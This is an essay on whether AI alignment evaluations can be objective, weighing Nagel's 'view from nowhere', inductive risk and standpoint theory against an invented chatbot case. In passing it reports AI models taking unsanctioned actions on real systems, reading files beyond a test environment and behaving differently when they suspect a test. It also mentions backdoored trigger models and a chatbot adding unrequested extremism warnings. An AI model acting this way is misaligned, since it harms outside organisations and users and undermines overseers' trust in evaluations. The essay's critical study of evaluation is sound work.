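# Can AI alignment evaluations be objective without a view from nowhere?

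## What alignment evaluations are and where human judgement enters them

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves safely and in line with its intended values. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. Some tests look at what a chatbot writes, for example whether it insults people or helps with a crime. Others look at the actions of agents, which are models that can run programs, open files or use the internet to finish a task. The results go into public safety reports and into decisions about whether to release, restrict or hold back a model.

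A safety report usually gives a verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed the rating because recent incidents had left it less certain, and it ran most of the evaluations in-house. People at the company decided which tests bear on catastrophic harm and how much doubt should move a rating from "very low" to "low", and others might have decided differently.

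One reply is that a proper test gives the same result whoever runs it. That ideal resembles what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere, a conception of the world that depends on no particular perspective. If no evaluator can take that view, objectivity in alignment evaluation has to mean something else, and what it can mean depends on where human judgement enters a test.

### One evaluation in six steps

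*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with democracy or media bias. Such concepts can't be observed directly, and people disagree about what they mean. The paper therefore separates the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it (annotation guidelines, scoring rules, classifiers) and the resulting numbers. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. In a similar, invented case, a developer wants to know how often its chatbot makes demeaning remarks about a religious minority. Six steps lead from that question to a decision.

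Before a developer can count harmful outputs, it has to define the harm, for example by deciding whether mocking a doctrine demeans the people who believe it. Wallach and colleagues suggest breaking the idea down into observable patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They also show how easily such a list can miss things. A colleague might notice that it leaves out slurs, and disabled people might object that it leaves out being called "inspirational".

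For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow. The 79% supports "most" rather than a precise share, because pairs of readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined value. The sample also grew out of four much-cited papers, so it leans towards one research tradition.

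**Writing the instructions.** The developer now needs instructions for its raters, the people who label a system's outputs, for example as safe or harmful. Someone must decide how raters should label a reply that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. Wallach and colleagues recommend examples, counterexamples and pilot studies to expose ambiguities. Without an explicit definition, raters use their own. In two widely used tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, raters had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

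Researchers sometimes leave key terms undefined on purpose. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, cites an influential 2022 paper in which Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. They left both words undefined and let crowdworkers apply them. This procedure is workable, but it assumes that crowdworkers' judgements track harmlessness, and Dung observes that the assumption plays no further part in the paper's discussion of its results.

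The team has to choose which conversations to start, because they can affect how a chatbot behaves. A chatbot may never make a demeaning remark when answering polite questions about religious festivals, but might do so readily after a user has spent ten messages complaining about the neighbours. The team can sample ordinary use or use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The practice comes from military war-gaming, by way of cybersecurity.

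Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Twenty saw the work as searching an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about coverage and the share of attacks that succeed. The other two saw it as detecting content already labelled harmful. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues attribute the split to disciplinary training, which is plausible, though the second group is very small. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single exchanges. This matters more for the invented case, because a test built that way would miss contempt that first appears in a chatbot's tenth message.

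Suppose the chatbot writes that followers of the religion are "simple people who do what their elders tell them". A rater scoring this output must decide whether it is demeaning. The possible raters Wallach and colleagues list include sociolinguists, who are skilled at spotting linguistic patterns; members of the group, who have experience of being the target; and crowdworkers, who cost little. Raters also differ in positionality, meaning the social position, experience and commitments from which they judge.

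Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI models, called model judges. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), describes one that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge scored test transcripts from 1 to 10 according to whether Mythos internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. Although nobody's taste or mood on the day affects such a score, people wrote the scale, decided what a 6 means and chose the judge.

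Human judgement also enters when a team chooses how to combine ratings. Suppose five raters read each of 1,000 replies. At least three raters call 40 of the replies "demeaning", and one or two raters say the same of another 60. A majority rule gives a rate of 4%, while a rule that counts any objection gives 10%. If one rater belongs to the religion the replies discuss, and was the only one to object in most of the 60 cases, the choice of rule determines how much that rater's judgement counts. The choice of cut-off can also change the result. Anthropic reported that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher; with a cut-off of 5, the share would have been at least 43%.

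**Interpreting the result for a decision.** If the developer treats anything under 5% as acceptable, the chatbot passes under the majority rule and fails under the other one. System safety engineers call such a threshold a criterion. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 papers and found that many came with no guidance on setting a meaningful criterion. Dung draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas to explain why evidence alone cannot supply one. Any threshold trades false alarms against missed harms, so choosing one means deciding which error is worse.

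Even a fixed threshold leaves room for judgement. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards was tested on running covert influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful level of manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons for doubt, though a more cautious reader could have treated the score as a warning. The overall verdict on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also depends on human judgement. It relies on a chain of eight main claims, including estimates that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

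### Contested values and checkable conduct

People who agree about every word a chatbot wrote can still disagree about whether it demeaned anyone. The same is true of whether it was offensive or fair, and of its even-handedness on political prompts, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports. Other evaluations check conduct with a verifiable outcome, such as whether an agent used credentials it had no permission to use. A complete log shows whether it did, regardless of the reader's values.

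Most of the recent incidents behind Anthropic's change of rating can be checked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The model's actions are on record, but calling them "unsanctioned" also requires a view of the exercise's intended scope, which the testers had to decide.

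Four other cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. The models had information that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Establishing that the access happened doesn't require a particular background, but how far it counts against the model's alignment, given what the model had reason to believe, is open to argument. Rating severity also takes judgement. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, and Anthropic rated the incident "low severity".

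An evaluator's standpoint, in the loose sense of perspective, matters in both kinds of test but affects them differently. When conduct can be checked, standpoint mostly affects where people look and how seriously they take what they find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked, and once the incident was found, there was nothing to dispute. When evaluators rate whether remarks are demeaning, standpoint can affect the rating itself. A member of the religion may know that "simple people" is an old taunt, which an outsider could learn. The member may also think a milder slight is enough to count as demeaning, and an outsider might still disagree, however much they learned.

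Many evaluations mix the two kinds. Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected. One common fairness measure, demographic parity, checks whether a system gives favourable results to different groups at equal rates. Anyone can verify the calculation, but whether fairness requires equal rates is a moral and political question. Dung argues that claims about alignment are "mixed claims", the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's name for empirical statements in which at least one term contains a value judgement.

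A serious reply to Dung is that researchers could state their results conditionally, for example, "If 'demeaning' means these patterns of language, the rate is 4%." People with opposed values could then accept the same finding. Dung grants that this might work in principle, but says that alignment researchers don't do it consistently. His evidence is a handful of prominent papers, and he admits that a full review would be needed. He also objects, and this seems right, that a result that depends on dozens of value choices would need dozens of conditions, and that choosing which to spell out takes a value judgement as well.

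### Repeatable, correct, legitimate

The question "Safe according to whom?" combines three complaints that need different answers. First, a critic may suspect that another team would have got a different result. This is a doubt about reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent measurements agree, and researchers have several statistics for measuring it. Second, the critic may think the test measures the wrong thing. This is a doubt about validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Five raters who all think that mocking a faith is harmless will give the chatbot nearly identical ratings. Those ratings would be highly reliable, but the test might still miss most of what it was meant to measure.

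An evaluation can be invalid even if its raters are unbiased. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped its choices, but said little about how much that awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, repeating the test will give the same reassuring result without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use. Wallach and colleagues suggest several ways to check for such failures. For the invented chatbot, the team could check whether its scores rise with any hostile text, which would mean that they measure rudeness.

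The remaining complaint, that the wrong people decided, is about legitimacy and can be valid even when the result is repeatable and correct. Dung distinguishes an ethical approach, on which researchers should look for the right values, from a political one, on which they should ground their choices in the public's values. He favours combining them, with citizens' panels as one source of advice among several. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov also separate correctness from legitimacy. According to the summary in MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, they argue that three leading ways of giving AI systems values (crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on written principles) provide neither enough reason to think controversial moral outputs are correct nor enough political legitimacy for them.

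CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* describes a paper in which Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber separate reasons for democratic procedures that appeal to better outcomes from reasons that appeal to legitimacy. The difference affects what counts as evidence. Members of the religious minority might belong on the chatbot team because they catch taunts that others miss, which an experiment can test. They might also belong there because the result governs how a widely used product talks about them, and that reason would still hold even if an experiment showed that they caught nothing extra.

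### Three proposed remedies

Nobody can remove the evaluator's perspective, but researchers and critics have proposed three main ways to deal with it. One is to build diverse teams, on the idea that people with different backgrounds will notice different things. In the chatbot case, members of the religion could help write the definition and the prompts as well as rate the replies. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate the definition from the technical instruments, partly because users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups can argue about a definition but may find a scoring procedure hard to engage with.

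Another proposal is that evaluators disclose their positionality. In their interview study, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that they all trained in human-computer interaction and that two specialise in online safety, particularly for young people. They explain how this shaped their attention to harm and to vulnerable users. Dung asks for similar openness, but more about the value assumptions in the work than about the people doing it. The chatbot's developer might follow him by stating that it did not count mockery of doctrine and showing how the 4% would change if it did.

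The last is adversarial review, in which people who are assigned or motivated to find faults in a claim examine it. The developer would give critics the 1,000 replies, the instructions and every individual rating. The critics, perhaps a rival laboratory or an organisation that represents the minority, would try to show that the 4% is wrong or that nobody can justify the 5% line.

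## Objectivity as detachment and its limits

Nagel treats objectivity as a matter of degree, although the phrase "view from nowhere" suggests a place that an evaluator either reaches or doesn't. In *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (1992), the historian Lorraine Daston quotes his definition, by which one view is more objective than another if it relies less on the makeup and position of the person who holds it, or on the kind of creature that person is. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel asks how far people can reconcile such a detached view with their personal one.

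### Stepping back

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, an earlier set of lectures, describes the method as stepping back to form a new conception that includes one's old view and its relation to the world. Suppose a rater sees nothing wrong with the chatbot's remark about "simple people who do what their elders tell them". She steps back, asks why it seems harmless to her, and learns that she has never heard the phrase as a taunt, though members of the religion have. Her new view explains both reactions. She can repeat the step, for example by asking why this taunt hurts more than others.

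Physics is Nagel's main example of successful detachment. People first realise that things in the world cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that these things also affect other objects and could exist with nobody there to perceive them, so the real nature of these things may be quite unlike their appearance. Finally, people try to describe that nature without mentioning how it looks, sounds or feels to anyone. Creatures with different senses could share the resulting physics if they could reason and do mathematics.

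This method leaves out the perceptions it started from, and those perceptions are real, so Nagel concludes that an objective account of the world will always be incomplete. He says the limits are "not merely practical", because no intelligence, however powerful, could overcome them. He also warns of false objectification, which is forcing a subject into a detached description that doesn't suit it. Sonia Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, quotes the later book's warning against turning "objective comprehensibility into a new standard of reality". A developer would make this mistake if it counted slurs per thousand replies, got zero, and concluded that none of the replies were insulting.

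To understand minds, Nagel proposes a different kind of detachment. Each person can think of her own point of view as one among many and use her imagination to grasp the others, while still treating them as points of view. David Hume gave similar advice to eighteenth-century art critics. Daston points out that he wanted them to take up other people's positions rather than escape position altogether. A rater can follow Hume's advice by asking how a remark sounds to the people it describes, though Nagel admits that imagination has limits.

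Many later critics attack a stronger view than Nagel's. He thinks detached understanding starts from the senses, improves by degrees and stays incomplete, so most of his account survives their criticism. Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science, mocked "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses Nagel's phrase for a picture of the world as it is, free of any distortion by human minds, and calls the prospects for such a science "fairly slim". Inkeri Koskinen's survey of the debate, *Values and Objectivity*, reports that philosophers of science have almost unanimously rejected that ideal.

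It's harder to say how anyone knows that stepping back has improved their view. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists' disputed attempts to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. He argued that they could trust a result only if they knew the detector worked, but could know that only if it gave the right result. In his view, careers, community interests and hopes for future work broke this circle, rather than the facts alone. Alignment evaluators face a similar problem. They come to trust a test for hidden misalignment when it finds some, but nobody knows beforehand which models have it.

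Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied to Collins that experimenters can settle such disputes with reasoned checks, including calibration. Evaluators can also calibrate a test by running it on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Dung describes suitable models from 2024, which Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Finding a planted fault shows that a test can work. Whether the test would also catch a fault that nobody planted depends on how similar the two faults are, and evaluators have to judge that for themselves.

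### Keeping values out of the evidence

An evaluator who can't detach herself completely might still keep her moral and political values away from the evidence. Max Weber proposed a version of this in 1904, in which a social scientist's values will guide the choice of question but should not affect the research that answers it. Koskinen describes the modern form, the value-free ideal, which Heather Douglas dates to the Cold War. Under this ideal, researchers may rely only on epistemic values when they collect evidence and accept or reject hypotheses. Epistemic values are qualities that make a theory good as a theory, such as accuracy, simplicity and predictive power. Moral, social and political values may influence what researchers study and what people do with the results.

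In the chatbot case, concern for the religious minority could lead the developer to run the test and later to fix the chatbot. But nobody should count a borderline reply as demeaning out of sympathy for the minority, or as harmless because the launch is next week. This advice is sound, but nobody can follow it completely, because "demeaning" contains a moral judgement, as "poverty" and "health" do. A rater who set aside all moral considerations couldn't apply the word.

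Koskinen also reports two objections from the philosopher Helen Longino, who locates objectivity in communities rather than individuals. The first is that evidence supports a hypothesis only against background assumptions, and researchers can often choose among several defensible sets of them. The second is that even a preference for simpler theories may have political roots. For example, an evaluator might attribute a model's odd behaviour to an ordinary bug and defend this as the simpler explanation. A colleague who sees deception may suspect that she also prefers it because it is more comfortable.

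### Letting rules decide

Another substitute for detachment is to reduce the role of individual judgment. Daston and Peter Galison trace this approach, which they call mechanical objectivity, in *Objectivity* (2007). Nineteenth-century scientists had begun to fear that they would adjust their observations to fit their theories, so they tried to report and picture results without interpreting them. Daston distinguishes this from the escape from perspective, which means removing what is peculiar to one person or group, whereas mechanical rules restrain a habit that everyone has. A rule can therefore stop people from adjusting their results and still reflect the perspective of whoever wrote it.

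Rules also help strangers trust one another. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professions turn to strict quantitative rules largely when outsiders distrust their judgement. Daston similarly argues that the natural sciences adopted the escape from perspective in the mid-nineteenth century because researchers increasingly worked across borders and levels of training and needed results they could pass on. She adds that scientists may even give up deeper or more accurate knowledge to get results they can share. AI developers have both reasons to favour benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring. The public has little reason to take a developer's word, and other laboratories want figures they can compare.

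Suppose the developer replaces its five raters with a program that flags any reply containing a listed slur or comparing members of the religion to animals, objects or a disease. Fatigue and preference for a particular company no longer affect the scoring, and the same 1,000 replies will get the same score next year. Anyone who wants to relax the standard after an awkward result has to edit the program, which other people can notice.

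Fixed scoring still depends on all the decisions people made beforehand: the list of slurs, the prompts and the version of the chatbot. People also have to choose a threshold and decide what a failure means. "Simple people who do what their elders tell them" contains no slur and no animal, so the program passes it every time. A human rater who knew the taunt would catch it. Personal peculiarities include talents as well as faults (Daston's example is an eye that can detect a very faint glow), and fixed scoring removes both.

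A model judge might catch the taunt, but it would apply an unwritten sense of "demeaning" learned in training. The developer would gain flexibility but lose some of the transparency that made the fixed rule attractive. Fixed scoring works better for checkable conduct, such as an agent's use of forbidden credentials.

### How much evidence is enough

Even with a clean score, a developer still has to decide whether to release a model. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this kind of decision. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when they have enough of it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting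 a hypothesis inductive risk.

A small calculation shows how it affects a release decision. Let p be the probability that a model is harmful. Withholding a safe model costs c in lost benefits, and releasing a harmful one costs L. The expected cost of release is then p × L, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) × c. Release is the cheaper choice when

p < c / (c + L).

Suppose two evaluators read the same test results and agree that a model has a 5% chance of being harmful. One thinks a harmful release would be nine times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe model, so she should approve release at any probability of harm below 10%. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, which puts his threshold at 1%. If needlessly withholding a safe model counts as a loss of 1, she calculates an expected loss of 0.45 from release and 0.95 from withholding, so she approves. He calculates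 an expected loss of 4.95 from release and the same 0.95 from withholding, so he refuses.

Neither has misread the evidence. Part of their disagreement may be factual, since L depends on how many people a harmful model would hurt. The rest is about how to weigh them against those who would have benefited. The calculation is crude because it leaves out other options, such as running more tests or releasing to a few users first. These options make the choice easier, but someone still has to decide when to stop testing.

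The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Both evaluators would then publish "5%", and a company board or a government would supply c and L. This seems right but incomplete. His argument also counts against verdicts such as "low" or "very low" risk, because a reader can't tell how much the word reflects the probability and how much it reflects someone's tolerance for it.

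Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports 5% has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also takes enough evidence. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence differs from accepting a claim about it. Douglas's version of the argument is harder to answer, because it concerns choices that researchers make long before they reach a final probability. Her *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of dioxins in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at different times and disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling borderline slides cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling them healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

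Alignment evaluators also face borderline cases, such as logs in which an agent may have misunderstood its permissions. An evaluator who counts these logs as violations might estimate a 7% probability of harm, while one who counts them as honest mistakes might estimate 3%. If L is 19, the threshold for release is 5%, so how the evaluator labels the ambiguous logs decides the outcome before the board sees an estimate.

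The evaluators could publish both figures, explain the difference, and leave the choice to the board. Jeffrey's critics tend to underrate this answer. It works for a few large ambiguities, but an evaluation may contain hundreds of small ones, and which of them an evaluator decides to report will depend partly on which errors she thinks are serious.

### Does alignment research handle its values badly?

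Dung thinks values affect alignment research more than they affect most sciences. He calls a field strongly value-laden if it involves much uncertainty, bears directly on important social decisions and relies on claims that contain value terms. Alignment research has no settled methods, companies use its results to decide which models to deploy, and researchers routinely use words like "safe" and "harmless" in their claims.

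One of his examples shows that even a general finding about what a training method achieves can depend on an opinion about what is good for people. Developers often train chatbots on ratings from users or crowdworkers. Someone might think that long, nuanced answers help people more than their ratings suggest, because such answers take effort to read. On that view, training on ratings teaches helpfulness less well than researchers believe.

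Dung then argues that the field manages its values badly, because researchers leave many value assumptions unstated and have no systematic method for choosing them. He fears this could create a false sense of security, or lead researchers to impose their own values on the public as if they were scientific findings. He also worries that a few profit-seeking companies do most of the leading work. They might practise "alignment washing", which means using safety research to improve their image while avoiding research that would hurt their business.

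His first claim holds for part of the field. Dung says he is discussing technical alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and a system can do that without the goals being good. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the triggered behaviour from their models. A reader who thought the behaviour harmless would still have to accept that finding. Inductive risk remains, because wrongly believing that a hidden fault has gone is usually worse than the opposite mistake. But the finding involves much less moral judgement than a rate of demeaning remarks. Dung concedes that some alignment research isn't value-laden, and the influence of values seems to vary more across the field than his general verdict suggests.

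The evidence for bad management is weaker. Dung notes that none of the empirical studies he cites calls an assumption "ethical" or "normative" in its abstract. This is a strict test, since a paper can define harmlessness clearly without calling the definition ethical. The larger review by Smart and colleagues supports his complaint about a lack of openness better than his own small sample does. Neither work shows that unstated values made a particular result wrong.

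Dung's main institutional remedy is more public funding, which he argues would leave researchers less exposed to commercial pressure. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of it from alignment research. His fallback claim, which is more modest and easier to accept, is that researchers with different funders, in different countries, would probably start from different assumptions and so could criticise one another's.

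### The case for detachment

Critics of detachment often rely on it themselves. Edward Said accused Western historians of assuming that Westerners could be objective about Islam and that Muslims could not. Catharine MacKinnon, a feminist legal scholar, went further and held that objectivity was nothing more than a way of serving the powerful. But Said's accusation works only if the historians were mistaken, and anyone who says they were is claiming a less distorted view than theirs. The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes "assumed" from "genuine" objectivity, which lets a critic make Said's accusation without giving up the ideal. When a member of the religion tells the developer that its raters missed a taunt, she can explain why they saw nothing wrong, so Nagel would call her view more objective than theirs rather than just another opinion.

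Detached descriptions are also useful for settling disagreements and for explaining, predicting and controlling events, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose two teams disagree about whether an agent tends to attack outside systems, then discover that only one team had left the internet connection open. That fact explains both results and lets each team predict what will happen next time. The encyclopedia notes that people can settle disagreements without such facts, for instance by a rule that the higher-ranking person is always right, and a laboratory that gave up on detachment might well end up settling them that way.

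The value-free ideal guards against wishful thinking, a real danger for a company that has spent heavily on a model and wants it to be safe. Douglas rejects the ideal but keeps this protection. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that values may affect how much evidence a researcher demands but may not replace evidence. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe may therefore insist on a 1% threshold, but neither her fear nor her employer's hopes may change her estimate of p. Developers can build some of this protection into their procedures by hiding from raters which model wrote a reply and by fixing the release threshold before anyone sees a score.

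Such measures fit Koskinen's own account of objectivity. The philosopher Ian Hacking wanted to drop the term, calling it an "elevator word" that people use to lift a claim above criticism. Koskinen replies that the term is useful in science because calling something objective means that people can safely rely on it, since someone has dealt with the important risks of error that come from human imperfection. Hiding the model's name reduces favouritism and fixing the threshold early makes it harder to change later, and neither requires an evaluator without a perspective. But people can guard only against failings they have thought of. Five raters who have never heard the taunt will miss it even if they don't know which model they are reading, which is why the philosopher Sandra Harding calls such neutrality "weak" objectivity.

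## Strong objectivity: examining the evaluator as well as the evidence

Harding (1993) begins *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* with a historical puzzle. From the 1970s onwards, feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences found sexist errors in work that had passed the usual checks. If politics only ever distorts research, it is hard to explain how researchers with open political aims could correct scientists who were supposed to be neutral.

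Many of these researchers had a simple explanation. They thought earlier scientists had been careless, and that anyone who followed the existing methods strictly would have avoided the mistakes. Harding agrees that carelessness was part of the trouble, but she thinks even strict use of the methods would have missed one kind of error. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture holds work as evidence at every stage of research, from the choice of problem to the decision to stop.
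2. When different observers repeat a study, the values on which they differ show up, because their results vary while the thing they are studying stays the same.
3. Values that all the observers share cause no such variation. Repetition can't reveal them, and ordinary method has no other procedure for finding them.
4. A community that excludes some groups, and whose members benefit from the exclusion, is therefore unlikely to notice the assumptions that support it.
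5. The lives of the people it leaves out raise questions about those assumptions that the insiders' lives don't raise, so research should start from those lives.
6. Researchers should also examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject.

Harding calls the last demand "strong reflexivity". She thinks the most critical study of a scientific community has to start from the lives of people whom that community has marginalized, so an evaluator would need to do more than write a frank paragraph about her own background.

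Steps 2 and 3 work well for a panel of raters. If one of the chatbot's five raters despises the religion and approves every insult, her ratings will differ from the other four raters' and the developer can ask why. But if none of the five knows the "simple people" taunt, they will all miss it, and their matching ratings will give the developer no reason to investigate.

Step 3 goes a little too far, because events sometimes expose a mistake that all the evaluators share. If they all assume that a test environment is sealed, they will learn otherwise when an agent reaches an outside company's systems. Harding would call that luck, since their method didn't require them to check. Her argument is strongest where no later event will reveal the evaluators' mistakes, as with most ratings of demeaning language.

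Step 5 needs the most support, and Harding's best example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups to concentrate on abstract work. The better women do this work, the less those men notice it as work, and some theorists have attributed it to nature. Anyone who starts from women's daily lives will ask why women do this work and how the arrangement affects the economy and the state. Harding insists that marginal lives supply the research problems and not the solutions, which may lie elsewhere, for instance with policymakers.

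In the chatbot case, the developer would talk to members of the religion before anyone wrote a definition or a prompt. Suppose several of them say that insults bother them less than the warning about extremism that the chatbot adds when they ask about a fasting day. No single warning is demeaning, so a rater reading one reply at a time would pass them all. The members have raised the question of why the chatbot adds these warnings, but the answer probably lies in the developer's safety training, which the members have never seen, and in whatever led the safety team to connect the religion with extremism.

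### Why Harding calls this more objectivity

Some feminists wanted to abandon the idea of objectivity because of its use in racist and sexist science. Harding keeps it because people need a way to describe the gap between how a group wants the world to be and how the world is. Feminists also need the idea for disputes among themselves, since some feminist accounts distort race or class.

She thinks the usual idea of objectivity is too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. It is too narrow because scientists look for bias only among people they already accept as qualified, and mainly when they test a hypothesis. They don't examine the choice of problem or the definition of key terms. An alignment team can hide the model's name from its raters and fix its release threshold in advance without asking who decided that mocking a doctrine doesn't count.

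The ideal of neutrality is too broad because it requires researchers to remove all social values, and Harding thinks some values have improved research. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) adds that neutrality becomes an obstacle when distorting values have shaped a project from the start. For example, a perfectly neutral rater who is given a bad definition will apply it faithfully.

Harding's candidates for good values are "democracy-advancing" ones. Kourken Michaelian, a philosopher sympathetic to her, complains in *Privileged Standpoints/Reliable Processes* (2008) that the phrase is little more than a placeholder. The complaint is fair, because a developer can't use this test to choose its values without knowing which values pass. In a later essay, *After Mr. Nowhere* (2015), Harding says that strong objectivity requires direction by social justice values. She cites the historian Robert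 Proctor's point that such direction doesn't inevitably make research less reliable. That is true, but it is harder to show that these values make research more reliable.

Harding rejects the proposal to keep neutrality as the goal and strengthen only the method. She finds it odd to tell researchers to act on political values in order to reach results free of them. She also says the results would still contain the assumptions of their time, which later generations and other people would notice.

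Her first reason is weak, because it is coherent for courts to appoint partisan lawyers on both sides in the hope of an impartial verdict. Her second reason implies that a developer that has consulted every group it can think of may say it has found and corrected certain assumptions, but can't certify that none remain.

### Perspective, advantage and achievement

Harding's argument belongs to standpoint theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces to Marxist feminists and other critical theorists of the 1970s. Hegel is usually named as its forerunner. He argued that the master-slave relation is easier to understand from the slave's side, and Marx and his followers made a similar claim about industrial workers. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, the philosopher Emily Tilton (2024) separates three claims that supporters and critics of the theory often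 conflate.

The mildest claim is that knowledge is situated, meaning that what people know is partial and depends on their history, experience and values. This alone is no reason to give one person's view more weight than another's. A developer that accepts the claim has reason to expect gaps in its raters' knowledge, but can't tell from the claim alone whom to hire next.

A bolder claim is that people in some marginal positions have an advantage on some questions. Tilton traces the advantage to evidence, friction and incentives. People whom others push into a demeaning role can see the pushing, which is evidence that the role isn't natural. They also feel friction between the stereotype and what they know of themselves. Because the social order puts them at a disadvantage, they have an incentive to find out how it works. People at the top have less of all three, and their experience may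 mislead them, since members of a lower-ranking group sometimes act out the stereotype in front of them to avoid trouble.

The remaining claim is that a standpoint is an achievement. Everyone has a perspective simply from their position in society, but Tilton uses "standpoint" to mean a critical understanding of how a system of oppression works, which people develop by studying, arguing and comparing experiences, often in groups. Many members of a disadvantaged group never develop one, and some sincerely accept the ideas that keep them disadvantaged.

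Tilton uses this distinction against the philosopher Quill Kukla, who in 2021 gave some everyday examples of standpoints. Disabled people know which building designs fail them, and the targets of bigotry see more of it because bigots hide it from others. Tilton replies that such knowledge takes almost no work to acquire, so it belongs to a perspective rather than a standpoint.

The difference between a perspective and a standpoint affects who should do which job in an evaluation. Almost anyone who grew up hearing "simple people who do what their elders tell them" could recognise it as a taunt, which takes only a perspective. Explaining what connects the taunt with the extremism warnings, and writing a definition that covers both, takes something closer to a standpoint. A developer that hires one member of the religion as a rater gets the first kind of knowledge but may wrongly believe that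 it also has the second.

### If every view is partial, why prefer any?

Feminist critics said both that impartiality is a false ideal and that male scientists were biased. Louise Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, calls the conflict between these complaints the bias paradox. If nobody can be impartial, it's hard to say what was wrong with the men's partiality. Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, points out that the problem isn't unique to feminists. It also arises for anyone who says that all evaluators have a standpoint and then objects that a developer's in-house evaluators are biased.

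Antony answers that bias is neither good nor bad in itself. By bias she means a tendency to lean one way, and people couldn't learn without many such tendencies, because any set of observations fits endless hypotheses. Children master a language by about age four, even though the limited speech they hear doesn't settle its grammar. On Noam Chomsky's theory, they can do this because they are born inclined to consider only certain grammars. Human vision likewise relies on built-in assumptions to get a three-dimensional scene from flat images.

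Antony argues that biases do harm when they operate in the wrong setting. For example, people seem to have an inborn tendency to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature, and she thinks social prejudice arises when useful tendencies like this one operate in bad circumstances. In an earlier paper, which Michaelian discusses, she said that a bias is good if it leads people towards the truth and bad if it leads them away, and that finding out which requires empirical study.

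This removes the contradiction, because one can deny that any real inquirer is impartial and still criticise a bias for producing errors. But the answer depends on a notion of truth that doesn't vary with the inquirer, and Michaelian argues that Harding has trouble here because she tries to do without it. He turns to her own example of a straight stick in a pond, which looks bent from one side and straight from another. The second view is better because the stick really is straight, and optics explains why the first view misled. Harding concludes only that different locations produce different accounts, which omits the most useful part of the comparison, that one account is more accurate and we can explain why.

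Michaelian is right about this, though his answer works better for some parts of an evaluation than for others. Old newspapers or recorded complaints could settle whether "simple people" is a taunt. But when two informed people disagree about the mildest slights, there may be no other vantage point that shows one of them is right.

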